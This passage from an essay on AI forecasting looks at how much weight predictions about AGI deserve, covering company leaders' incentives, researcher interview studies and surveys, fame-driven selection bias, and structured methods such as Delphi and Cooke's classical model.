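Todd's rule doesn't settle whether leaders' forecasts run late by a number of months or by a multiple of the predicted time, which matters a great deal for longer visions. A six-month forecast that takes eighteen months is twelve months late, but it also takes three times as long as predicted. For Hassabis's two to three years, a delay of up to twelve months would put AGI in October 2030 at the latest. If leaders are instead wrong by a factor of up to three, it could arrive as late as October 2035. The difference would be larger still for Amodei's hope, also in "Machines of Loving Grace", that AI could compress decades of biology into a few years. We can't tell from the short-range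 claims which kind of error leaders make, because both versions fit them.

Eighteen months is also a short test period, and all the groups were tested during the same burst of progress. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. It did, so anyone who habitually predicts fast progress was bound to look good. Taylor scored predictions about 2025 soon after that year ended and found that most had overestimated AI. She warned of a selection effect, since people who make striking short-range predictions are more likely to be optimists. AI Forecast Ledger found only one success among five settled forecasts, but it looks for "the loudest public predictions", so its 20% success rate isn't a base rate for company leaders either. The one success came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that AI could kill everyone, who forecast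 that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

The groups' ranking applies only to predictions about what AI can do. Todd agreed with most forecasters that AI would have no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't. Leaders who expected agents to change companies' output in 2025 were too early, as was the enthusiast in Taylor's collection who thought a single Chinese agent, Manus, would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Someone who trusted the leaders on capability and the cautious majority on jobs would have done better than someone who trusted either group on both.

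### Inside knowledge and self-interest

Company leaders might sound optimistic because they know more than outsiders, since they watch models in training and see how their own staff use them. In his talk at the Council, Amodei said that Anthropic had held back its first Claude model for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT appeared. Anyone inside the company during those months could have predicted the following year's chatbots with unusual confidence. OpenAI's modest forecast about discoveries also suggests that leaders report what they see, at least some of the time.

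But a head start of six months helps with forecasts for the next year or so, and much less with forecasts for 2035. It also can't explain errors about the present. Amodei could have asked someone how much of Anthropic's code AI was writing in October 2025, but he still gave a figure well above Redwood Research's estimate for the company as a whole. Redwood's researcher thought Amodei had a vague sense of the number and expressed it in a misleading way, and pointed out that Amodei gains when people believe both that his prediction came true and that AI is advancing quickly.

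Bold claims can bring in investors, staff and political influence. Marcus observes that Musk's errors about dates are always in the direction that raises his companies' share prices, and criticises journalists for reporting such predictions without mentioning his track record. If Musk's errors were random, some of his dates should have been too late. A leader whose errors are all in the same direction is either biased or has a strong motive, and a listener can correct for them without knowing which.

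Company leaders can also benefit from pessimism. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who suspects that some company leaders warn about AI's dangers because they want regulations that would keep out new competitors. If a company can benefit from either a hopeful or a frightening forecast, its interests don't show whether the forecast is right.

Leaders may also believe what they say because that belief led them to start their companies. Amodei told the Council that he and his co-founders were among the first to notice, around 2019, that models improved steadily with more computing power and data, and that this conviction was part of why they founded Anthropic. People who thought AI would stall had little reason to start an AI company, so leaders can be sincere and still, as a group, be more optimistic than the evidence justifies. The same selection effect may also have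 shaped the dates AGI researchers gave in Armstrong's collection.

Some invented percentages show why an admission that hurts the speaker deserves more weight than another announcement that AGI is near. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a company leader would announce that AGI is near if it were, and a 70% chance if it weren't, because the announcement is good for business either way. The ratio is about 1.3, so a listener who thought there was a 20% chance that AGI was near should raise that only to 24%. Now suppose the same leader says a product will take two years longer than planned. He loses money by saying so, and would probably do it only if he had to. If there is a 40% chance he would say it when it is true and a 5% chance when it is false, the ratio is eight, and a listener who gave the delay a 20% chance should raise that to 67%.

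Amodei's own assessment is somewhere between the two. In 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the underlying technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there", but added that he hadn't foreseen the specific direction of progress in code. An error of a year or two matters much less in a forecast for 2040 than in one for the next six months.

### Predictions that help to bring about what they predict

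Leaders' predictions also affect what happens. Mark Fisher and John Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, make this argument most fully in *Making AI Inevitable*. They set aside whether AGI would be good or bad and ask why people disagree about whether it will transform society.

They divide the participants into "transformationalists" and "skeptics". Strong transformationalists, such as Kurzweil, think the transformation is inevitable, while weak ones think it is only likely. Weak sceptics, such as Modis, accept that people can predict technology over long periods but reach different conclusions from the transformationalists. Strong sceptics doubt that anyone can usefully make such predictions.

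According to Fisher and Severini, the two camps disagree over three questions that technical knowledge can't settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and whether we would recognise it; how far ahead it makes sense to predict technology; and whether innovation will speed up, continue steadily or slow down. On the third, they contrast Kurzweil's accelerating curves with a 2020 study by economists who estimated that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so each new idea takes more research effort than the last. Fisher and Severini want historians, philosophers and political theorists to join the debate because computer scientists have no special authority on such questions.

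Fisher and Severini end with an argument about self-fulfilling predictions. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that people would stop at nothing to build superintelligent machines first, because the winner would gain so much. Fisher and Severini instead trace the race to the belief that AGI is inevitable. A company or government that believes this will race to get there before its rivals, who will see it racing and do the same. They conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be mainly because enough of the powerful companies and states competing to build it believed that it was. A government that understood how uncertain the predictions are would feel freer to slow down or choose a different course.

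In his talk, for example, Amodei forecast that AI would soon match Nobel Prize winners and argued that the United States must keep its most advanced chips from China because whoever has more chips will have better models. Someone who accepts the forecast has a strong reason to accept the policy, and the policy gives China a strong reason to build its own chips. Amodei's forecast about code may have had a similar effect on a much smaller scale. Redwood Research points out that Anthropic's staff may use AI as much as possible partly to test the company's own product, which would raise the percentage he was predicting.

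The best reply is that belief can attract funding for research but can't make it succeed. Simon and Minsky were as confident as any company leader today, and American funders supported the field for years, but machines still couldn't do all human work by 1985. Musk's companies have had plenty of money and conviction, and he has still missed his predicted dates. Amodei says that he and his colleagues first measured the benefits of larger models when training one cost $1,000 or $10,000, before there was much of a race. They forecast that the trend would continue to models costing billions, and so far it has.

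Amodei's own figures can be used to estimate how much each side of this argument explains. He told the Council that the cost of reaching a given level of intelligence was falling by a factor of about four a year, while companies' spending was rising by a factor of about ten, for a combined factor of about forty. On a logarithmic scale, which suits growth that multiplies, the extra spending accounts for about 62% of this (log 10 ÷ log 40). If investors lost faith and spending stopped growing, progress on this measure would continue at well under half its former pace. It would probably slow further, because much of the research that makes models cheaper also depends on investors. On these figures, investors' belief has a large influence on when advanced AI arrives, but none on whether it is possible.

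Fisher and Severini's argument is no reason to think AGI less likely, because a self-fulfilling prediction still comes true. It does suggest treating some forecasts as plans. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said that AI would write most of the code for certain projects there within 12 to 18 months. He could do a lot to make that happen, because the people on those projects work for him. He has much less control over whether other companies find the results useful, and none over whether a new idea that his researchers need will come in time.

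## Interviews with selected researchers

Company leaders and their critics choose when to speak, and journalists choose which of their remarks to repeat. An interview study reduces this selection because the interviewers approach the researchers, ask them all similar questions and promise not to name them. But the interviewers still choose whom to approach, and researchers can decline.

### From 182 invitations to 25 interviews

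*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes 25 interviews from August and September 2025. Each lasted 40 to 60 minutes and dealt with AI systems that could take over AI research. Some people expect such systems to cause an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a better one faster than the last. Twenty of the 25 participants named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

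The 80% figure covers only the 25 people who agreed to be interviewed, out of 182 invited, though a headline writer could easily misreport it as "80% of AI researchers". The interviewers found those 25 in three ways.

| Route | Interviewed | Whom it tends to find | Whom it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for papers using phrases such as "intelligence explosion" | 7 | People who build AI research tools, or who care enough about the idea to defend or attack it | People who never thought the idea worth a paper |
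| Workshops at two major AI conferences in 2024 | 8 | People already working on self-improving models, AI for science and similar subjects | People in other branches of AI |
| Personal contacts and recommendations | 10 | People known to the interviewers or to earlier participants | People outside those circles |

Finding researchers through paper searches could have pushed the result either way, since the searches turned up critics as well as believers. Finding them through workshops probably made self-improving AI look more feasible, because few people spend years on something they think can't work. The workshops' effect on the level of worry is harder to guess, but someone who thought the work catastrophic might have chosen another subject.

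Recruiting through personal contacts probably skewed the result towards worry. Many of the contacts came through MATS, a programme that trains people to work on AI safety and also funded the study. The interviewers asked participants to recommend people who might disagree with them. This helps, but the opponents people can name have usually joined the same argument already, so the method tends to miss researchers who have never thought about it.

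Of the 182 people invited, 157 didn't take part. The share of all invitees who hold the majority's view could therefore be anywhere from 11% (20 of 182), if none of the 157 hold it, to 97%, if all of them do. The interviews alone can't narrow this range. People who find the subject silly have little reason to give up an hour for it, which suggests that the true figure is below the 80% found among those interviewed, although some company researchers may have refused because they weren't free to discuss what they had seen.

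Hubert Dreyfus, for example, refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey, replying, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." They worried that other sceptics felt the same way, so they picked 28 people who hadn't answered and pressed them by email to respond. Only three did. Their answers gave no sign that non-respondents expected AI later than respondents did, but three people are too few to represent the almost 400 who hadn't answered.

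Field and colleagues call their 25 participants "leading researchers", but five of the nine academics were PhD students. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Those companies employ a much smaller share of the world's AI researchers, so the overall results lean towards their staff's views wherever those differ from other researchers' views.

### How conversations became percentages

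Summarising an hour-long interview requires judging whether a participant "expects" something or "is worried about" it. Field drew up the list of themes alone after conducting interviews and reading the transcripts. The team used Anthropic's model Claude to sort participants into categories for the charts, including the one on risk. Claude received the anonymised transcripts one at a time and could answer "unsure". The team did not calculate how often two people reading the same transcripts would have agreed.

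A more specific weakness is that the instructions for Claude, in the example Field and colleagues published, included the kind of organisation each participant worked for. A reader may take an ambiguous remark as more sceptical when it comes from a professor than when it comes from a company employee. If Claude did the same, it would exaggerate the difference between the two groups, which is one of the main findings. Field and colleagues could easily have hidden the affiliations.

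Some of the counts are also hard to reconcile. The paper's summary reports that 17 of 25 participants (68%) expected companies and governments to increasingly keep AI with advanced research abilities for their own use. In the main text, only 20 participants had a clear view on whether companies would release such models, and half of those 20 expected companies to keep the models internal. One passage mentions two participants who dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself, but another reports that all but one accepted it as possible. Slightly different definitions might explain these differences, but a reader who quotes the 68% should know that the main text gives 50% on a similar question.

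The order of the questions may also have mattered. Participants had spent much of the interview describing how AI would automate research before the interviewers asked, in the eleventh of 14 questions, how much this worried them compared with other AI risks. Koehler's review suggests that imagining a future in this way makes it seem more likely.

### Company researchers and academics

Researchers at the leading companies mostly thought there was a clear path to automating their own work. Academics more often expected large obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher expected the change to be gradual. All the company researchers said they discussed the subject regularly with colleagues, while one PhD student doubted that most AI researchers ever thought about it.

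Participants offered several explanations. A former company researcher said that people inside the companies had seen one objection after another turn out to be false. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". Others pointed out that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and that companies need to impress investors.

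Company researchers' greater confidence deserves extra weight if it comes from seeing better evidence, but not if they were already confident when they joined. To find out which is true, someone would have to interview the same people before and after they changed jobs. The four former company researchers come closest to such a test, since they have seen inside the companies and no longer work there. Their views on how AI will develop were mixed, but four people are too few to settle the question.

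### What 25 conversations can show

The most useful part of the study is the reasons participants gave, which a survey that asked only for a date would have missed. Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought that producing ideas would be easy but telling good ones from bad would be hard. One PhD student argued that this is because most research ideas are mediocre and a few are enormously valuable, even experts with decades of experience struggle to pick out the valuable ones, and AI models tend to learn what is typical of their data. Anyone can test this argument by checking whether AI gets better at predicting which experiments will succeed.

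Interviews are also a good way to find the range of opinion. If one researcher in ten holds some view, a random group of 25 has a 93% chance of including at least one who does (1 − 0.9^25). Looking for people who disagree, as the interviewers did, should raise that chance.

These interviews are much worse at measuring how common a view is. Even if the 25 researchers had been a random sample and everyone invited had agreed to take part, 20 out of 25 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 59% to 93%. Field and colleagues say they make no definitive claims about a consensus.

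A count of opinions also cannot show that the majority is right. That requires predictions that can be checked against events, and one company researcher made one. This participant assumed that METR's time horizon would keep doubling every four months and thought AI might need five more doublings to reach 40-hour tasks. That would take 20 months, which puts the milestone in April or May 2027. Anonymity makes participants more candid, but it also means that nobody will be able to add the result to a named person's record.

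### Martin Ford's famous interviewees

For *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), the futurist Martin Ford interviewed 23 people chosen for their eminence, including Hinton, Hassabis, LeCun and Marcus. He asked each for the year by which there would be at least a 50% chance of human-level AI. Five declined, and most of the other 18 answered on condition that their guesses stay anonymous.

Only Kurzweil and Brooks went on the record, and they gave the earliest and latest answers, 2029 and 2200. The first three guesses listed on the website of the publisher Packt are 2029, 2036 and 2038. The average was 2099, according to The Verge.

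The average of 2099 depends heavily on Brooks's guess of 2200. Without him, it would have been about 2093. If he had said 3000, it would have been about 2143, even with every other guess unchanged. Luckbox's *When Will Science Achieve AI* gives the same average but adds that a number of participants thought AGI might arrive within twenty years, which the average alone doesn't show.

The famous researchers in Ford's group gave later dates on average than ordinary machine learning researchers, whereas Minsky apparently gave an earlier date than his colleagues in 1970. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey in which ordinary machine learning researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at all tasks within 45 years, or by about 2061. The average date from Ford's group was almost four decades later, even though human-level AI is a less strict standard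 than "all tasks". The two figures are different kinds of average, so the size of the gap means little, but the comparison gives no sign that fame made people more optimistic.

Fame also takes time to acquire, so a book of interviews with the most eminent people in a field tends to record the views of those who have already done their best-known work. Ford's book includes neither Amodei nor Altman, because in 2018 neither was as well known for AI as the people he chose.

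### Asking everyone who publishes

AI Impacts, the research project for which Katja Grace found the error in Armstrong and Sotala's data, instead asks as many researchers as it can reach. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) describe its October 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They collected the names of people who had published in 2022 in six leading AI conferences and journals, and found working email addresses for 18,459 of them. They offered each person $50 and sent several reminders, and 2,778 (15%) responded.

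This response rate is hardly better than the 14% that Field and colleagues got, but the respondents were less likely to be enthusiasts. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people with strong views on AI risk had less reason to come forward. Only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when human-level AI would arrive, whereas Field and colleagues looked for people who had worked on or thought about closely related questions. Respondents who had thought a lot about the dangers of AI gave a median 9% chance that it would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about them. Whether thinking about the risk causes worry or results from it, a study that seeks out people who have thought about the subject will find more worry than there is in the field as a whole.

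To find out who was missing, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among those who responded as among those who didn't. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the rest, so having too few of them makes the survey's date slightly too late. The shortage of industry researchers would also make the date too late if they are as confident as those Field and colleagues interviewed, although most of the personal characteristics the survey team checked made no significant difference to the dates. Company researchers whose work is secret may also have no recent paper, in which case they would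 never receive an invitation.

Grace defends these methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which compares the 15% response rate with 4% for a larger recent survey of AI researchers. In 2024 her team also included a link where people who didn't want to take part could explain why. Only 12 used it, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from present ones. So some people stay away because of their opinions, but 12 replies are too few to estimate how many.

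Uneven response rates can bias a survey more than low ones. Müller and Bostrom combined four groups, and 65% of the people they invited from two AGI conferences replied, compared with 10% of the members of a Greek AI association. The AGI conferences supplied 20% of the invitations but 42% of the answers. The median date among their attendees was 2040, while the other groups' medians were between 2048 and 2050. The combined median, since quoted as the view of "experts", was also 2040. A smaller survey at a similar conference in 2009 had the same problem. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* describes the attendees as expert but probably "highly selected for being optimistic" about dates.

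### How the wording moves the date

Small changes in the question move these dates by decades, even with a perfect sample. The 2023 survey randomly assigned respondents different versions of the question, so differences between respondents can't explain the results below.

| What the survey asked | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| When machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, asking for the year that matches a given probability | 2040 |
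| The same, asking for the probability by a given year | 2057 |
| The same, with both versions combined | 2047 |
| When machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

The first two rows should match, because someone who thinks there is an even chance by 2040 should say "2040" when asked for the year and "50%" when asked about 2040. Instead, people asked for a year gave one 17 years away, while people asked for a probability implied one 34 years away.

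Stranger still, the forecast date for automating all occupations was 69 years later than the date for all tasks, even though machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years. Before answering about all jobs, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon may make full automation seem more distant than the abstract phrase "every task" does, but Grace and colleagues don't know whether this explains the gap.

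Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and the analysts had to fit a curve to each person's answers and then average the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement, so a result like "researchers expect AI by 2047" depends partly on the analysts' choices.

AI Impacts asks almost identical questions in each survey, so changes in the answers are more informative than any single date. The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT appeared. Researchers were evidently responding to events, as they should, but someone who had made long-term plans around the 2022 date would have had to revise them within about a year.

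### The survey answer on mathematics

One question in the December 2024 survey has already had a clear test. It asked when AI, shown a set of famous open mathematical problems like the Millennium Prize problems, would be able to "solve one without more input from humans". The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem.

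The survey's wording can't explain much of this miss. It asked when a leading laboratory could build such a system, not when one would choose to, which should have made the dates earlier. A different panel of experts considered an easier version of the question that also counted AI that "substantially" assists in solving a Millennium Prize problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040, which was also far too cautious.

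Missing respondents are not a good explanation either. Including more industry researchers might have moved the median some years earlier, but it would have reached 2026 only if half of all respondents had expected success within two years. The field as a whole seemed to think this was a long way off. Good sampling makes a survey better evidence of what researchers believe, but it can't correct a mistake most of them share.

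The same researchers have also been too cautious about some easier tasks. In 2016 they expected AI to outperform people at writing high-school essays by 2026, but students were handing in ChatGPT's essays by early 2023. The researchers don't always expect progress too late, though. When AI Impacts repeated 18 of the 2016 questions about specific tasks in later surveys, they moved 15 of their dates later.

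### Selection by fame

We learn which few researchers were right only after the event. This makes it hard to rely on their views in advance, though doing so seems sensible given how wrong the typical researcher can be.

Suppose 100 people each make a bold prediction about AI, and each has a 10% chance of being right. About ten of them will be. Journalists interview those ten, publishers offer them contracts, and nobody remembers the other 90. Now the ten each make another bold prediction. Their ability hasn't changed, so each still has a 10% chance, and on average only one will be right again. There is a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) that at least one of the original 100 will get both predictions right by luck alone and appear to have exceptional foresight.

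Fame carries no information in this example, but in others it can be a bad sign. Imagine equal numbers of careful and reckless forecasters. A careful one makes one extreme prediction every ten years, on good evidence, and is right half the time. A reckless one makes an extreme prediction every year and is right one time in ten. Over a decade, the careful forecaster averages half a success and the reckless one averages one. A forecaster known only for one spectacular success is therefore twice as likely to be reckless as careful.

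Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang found this pattern among professional economists. In a 2010 paper, they studied forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005 in a *Wall Street Journal* survey that asked about 50 economists every six months to predict figures such as interest rates and unemployment. They counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average forecast. The economists who were best at predicting extreme outcomes had worse records overall, and the one with both the highest number and the highest proportion of correct extreme forecasts had the worst record. Denrell and Fang found the same effect in two laboratory experiments. They argue that people who overreact to weak evidence make more extreme forecasts, and so are also the ones who correctly predict extreme outcomes.

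Journalists can make the selection worse by favoring overconfident experts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). They gave more than 80,000 probabilities, typically for whether something would increase, decrease or stay the same. As a group, they did little or no better than someone who gave each outcome an equal chance. The experts whom the media consulted most were more overconfident than their less famous colleagues, which is understandable because a guest with one big idea and no doubts makes better television than one who keeps adding qualifications.

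Neither study covered AI, and Tetlock's experts were commentators who had not built the things they were predicting, whereas many prominent AI researchers have. But interviews and headlines also determine which AI researchers most people hear about.

### When skill leads to fame

In the example of the 100 forecasters, all were equally good, which is unlikely. Suppose instead that ten of them have real insight and a 50% chance of being right, while the other 90 have a 10% chance. On average, five of the skilled forecasters and nine of the others succeed, so 14 people become famous. About 3.4 of their next 14 predictions will be right (5 × 0.5 + 9 × 0.1), or 24%. A forecaster picked at random from the original 100 would be right 14% of the time.

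One successful prediction deserves some weight, though most people who have just become famous for one were lucky. A second success deserves more, because most people who have been right twice are skilled, and their third prediction has a 39% chance of coming true. How much a listener should infer from a forecaster's fame therefore depends on how much forecasters differ in ability and how many successes made that forecaster famous.

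Many AI researchers also became famous for work that is harder to achieve by luck than a single correct prediction. Hinton worked on neural networks for decades while most of the field preferred other methods, and he had to judge correctly, repeatedly, which technical problems he could solve. This is good evidence that he understands what neural networks can learn, but not that he understands hospitals, as his advice about radiologists showed.

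Academic reputation doesn't seem to affect researchers' forecasts either. When Grace and colleagues divided a sample of respondents into four groups by number of citations, they found no significant difference in when the groups expected human-level AI. Each group had only about 60 people, so they could have missed a modest difference. They also didn't test whether highly cited researchers' forecasts are more accurate.

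Prominent people can also fill gaps in the surveys. Industry researchers and highly cited researchers were less likely than average to answer the 2023 survey, and some prominent people know about models that nobody outside their company has seen. Over the 18 months that Todd examined, company leaders predicted the pace of progress more accurately than the average researcher did.

Eric Schmidt was well known long before he made his forecast about AI mathematicians, but Todd picked out that forecast in October 2026, after OpenAI had announced its Millennium Prize result. Anyone deciding how far to trust Schmidt's next forecast needs a list of the others he made in 2025, including those nobody has had a reason to quote.

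## The Delphi method and later ways of questioning experts

To avoid selecting experts for their fame, an organiser can choose the experts and the questions in advance, then use every answer. In structured elicitation, the experts also answer separately, and the organiser combines their judgements using a rule. The AI Impacts surveys do much of this, but they ask each person only once and treat all respondents alike. Other methods let experts learn from one another, or give more weight to those who do well on a test.

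### RAND's study of the next fifty years

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method from the late 1940s so that experts could respond to one another's arguments without meeting. Gordon and Helmer used it to forecast up to fifty years ahead in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). They approached about 150 experts, and 82 responded, including 42 RAND staff or consultants. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart, and about 15 of its members replied to each.

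In the first round, the science panel listed inventions that the world urgently needed and that seemed feasible within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer reduced these to 49. In the second round, each expert gave the probability that each invention would arrive in each of several periods. Gordon and Helmer used these answers to work out the year by which each expert gave each invention a 50% chance of arriving, then took the panel's median. In the third round, they told the panel how far its members agreed and asked dissenters for their reasons. In the fourth, they shared those reasons with the panel and asked for new dates.

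One item was the repair of hereditary defects by altering genes. The median answer moved from 1993 to 2000 and stayed there, while the middle half of the answers narrowed from 1982–2033 to 1990–2010. The question was only when this would be feasible, and the median was almost exactly right, since in 2000 doctors in Paris reported that gene therapy had worked in infants with an inherited immune disease. For another item, widespread use of drugs to change people's personalities, the median moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. Gordon and Helmer couldn't tell how much the arguments had caused these changes, because they had also reworded questions, and some experts had joined or left between rounds.

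### The forecasts on automation

The automation panel's final list had 25 items in order of median date. Where the table gives two years for an item's median, the item was between items with those median dates on the list.

| Forecast | Median date | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers look up legal information | 1974 to 1979 | Right; lawyers could search the Lexis database from 1973 |
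| Automation of offices and services displaces 25% of the workforce | 1974 to 1979 | Missed; American employment grew during the 1970s |
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1974 to 1979 | About forty years late |
| Widespread automatic decisions in industrial and national planning | 1979 | Too vague to mark |
| Widespread use of robots for refuse collection and housework | 1979 to 1990 | Missed; robot vacuum cleaners are common, but little else is |
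| A machine scores above 150 on standard IQ tests | 1990 | About 35 years late |
| Automated highways and self-steering cars | 1990 to 2010 | Missed; some cities have driverless taxis, but highways are not automated |
| A direct link between brain and computer extends human intelligence | 2010 | Missed |
| International agreements use the wealth from automation to guarantee everyone a minimum income | 2024 | Missed |

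The panel's record would look somewhat better in a count of all 25 items, because the table leaves out easier ones, such as direct links between shops and banks for checking credit. But on machine intelligence the panel, like the founders of AI, expected within a few decades what took about sixty years.

The IQ forecast also shows what can go wrong when experts converge. The panel first considered when computers would become the most significant intelligence on Earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". Gordon and Helmer replaced this question with the IQ test. The median answer in the third round was 1995, and the middle half of the answers fell between 1985 and 2025. In the last round they explained that the machine only had to answer printed questions, and the middle half narrowed to between 1984 and 2000. If AI reached this standard in about 2025, as seems likely, the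 third-round range just included the right answer and the final range missed it by about 25 years.

### Agreement and accuracy

When Gordon and Helmer repeated a question, the spread of answers typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original size. They called this reasonably satisfactory, but did not claim that the forecasts were reliable. The population panel agreed that the world would gain about two billion people by 2000, for a total of 5.1 billion. The real increase was about three billion. The panel had deliberately forecast slower growth than past trends implied, so in this case its judgement made the forecast worse.

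The experts were also too confident. On average, the year by which they thought an event was 90% likely was 1.8 times as far away as the year by which they thought it was 50% likely. For the IQ test, with a median 26 years away, that ratio implies they were 90% confident it would happen by about 2011.

Gordon and Helmer listed many of the study's faults, including that perhaps most of the questions were ambiguous and that experts answered some outside their specialities. They also thought they should have pressed dissenters harder for reasons, since someone far from the median may turn out to be right. Anonymity removes the influence of a famous name or a good speaker, but an expert who sees the group's median still feels some pressure to move towards it.

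RAND tested the method in 1968 on questions with known answers. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, reports that anonymous feedback improved group estimates more often than not, while face-to-face discussion tended to make them worse. How much people changed their answers depended on how far they were from both the group's median and the truth. This suggests that Delphi can work because people who know the answer hold firm while those who are guessing move towards them. But nobody in 1964 knew when a machine would pass an IQ test, so there may have been no better-informed minority for the others to follow.

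RAND also published Harold Sackman's severe 1974 assessment of Delphi. He found that conventional Delphi studies fell short of ordinary scientific standards for choosing participants, designing questions and checking reliability. A Delphi median is therefore good evidence of what a panel thought after hearing the arguments, but much weaker evidence of what will happen.

### Cooke's classical model

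Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, tests experts and weights their answers by the results. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, distinguish target questions, whose answers nobody knows, from calibration questions, which come from the same field and have answers the organisers know or will soon know.

For each question an expert gives three values. The first is low enough that the expert sees only a 5% chance of the truth being lower. The second is the median, and the third is high enough to leave a 5% chance of the truth being higher. The three values divide the scale into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The organisers then calculate two scores:

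*C* = P(χ² ≥ 2*N* × Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*))

*I* = average over the questions of Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/*rᵢ*)

The calibration score *C* is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, so a score near zero means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the expert's result. *N* is the number of test questions, *pᵢ* is the share of true answers that should fall in bin *i*, and *sᵢ* is the share that did. χ² is a standard statistical distribution, here with three degrees of freedom.

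*I* measures informativeness, and *rᵢ* is the share of the whole scale that bin *i* covers. An expert who says that a figure lies somewhere between 1 and 1,000 may be well calibrated but isn't much help, and gets a low *I*. The weight is the product of the two scores, unless calibration falls below a cut-off, often 0.05:

weight = *C* × *I* if *C* is at or above the cut-off, and 0 otherwise

Finally, the organisers scale the weights to add up to 100%. Suppose three experts answer ten test questions, each time giving a range from their 5% value to their 95% value. The cautious expert's ranges each cover half of the scale, the precise expert's each cover a quarter, and the overconfident expert's each cover a tenth.

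| Expert | True answers in the four bins | *C* | *I* | *C* × *I* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 20% |
| Precise | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 80% |
| Overconfident | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0% |

The overconfident expert gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten correct answers fell outside them. Suppose that on the target question the cautious expert's answers imply a 50% chance of some event by 2040, the precise expert's 70% and the overconfident expert's 15%. The simple average is 45%. The weighted average, which gives the overconfident expert no weight, is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 70%, or 66%.

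Researchers have tested this model unusually thoroughly. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) count 49 studies since 2006, in which 516 experts made 6,508 assessments of calibration questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 of them. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32, but that comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to judge them. Colson and Cooke therefore also used some of the calibration questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies on a score that combines calibration and informativeness. The advantage came from much narrower ranges, while calibration was somewhat worse than with equal weights.

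All these tests used calibration questions, because the answers to the target questions are seldom known in time. They don't show that an expert who estimates this year's figures well will also estimate those for 2045 well. The tests are also short, with about 13 questions per expert. With a cut-off of 0.05, roughly one perfectly calibrated expert in twenty will get no weight by chance.

The choice of test questions also matters. A 2016 test on image recognition would probably have given Geoffrey Hinton a high weight, but listeners needed to know whether hospitals would still employ radiologists. Questions about hospital staffing would have better tested his judgment on that. Good questions take work to write, which is one reason Hanea and Nane call the method "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*.

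### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* presents it as a modified Delphi procedure for fields such as conservation, where experts have little time or money for a more elaborate one.

The experts first investigate the question alone. Each gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and the chance that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. Asking for the extremes first discourages people from fixing on a best guess and adding a little to each side. A facilitator then shows the group everyone's estimates without names, and the experts discuss their evidence and what the question means, without having to agree. Each then makes a second estimate in private, and the organisers combine these, usually by averaging them.

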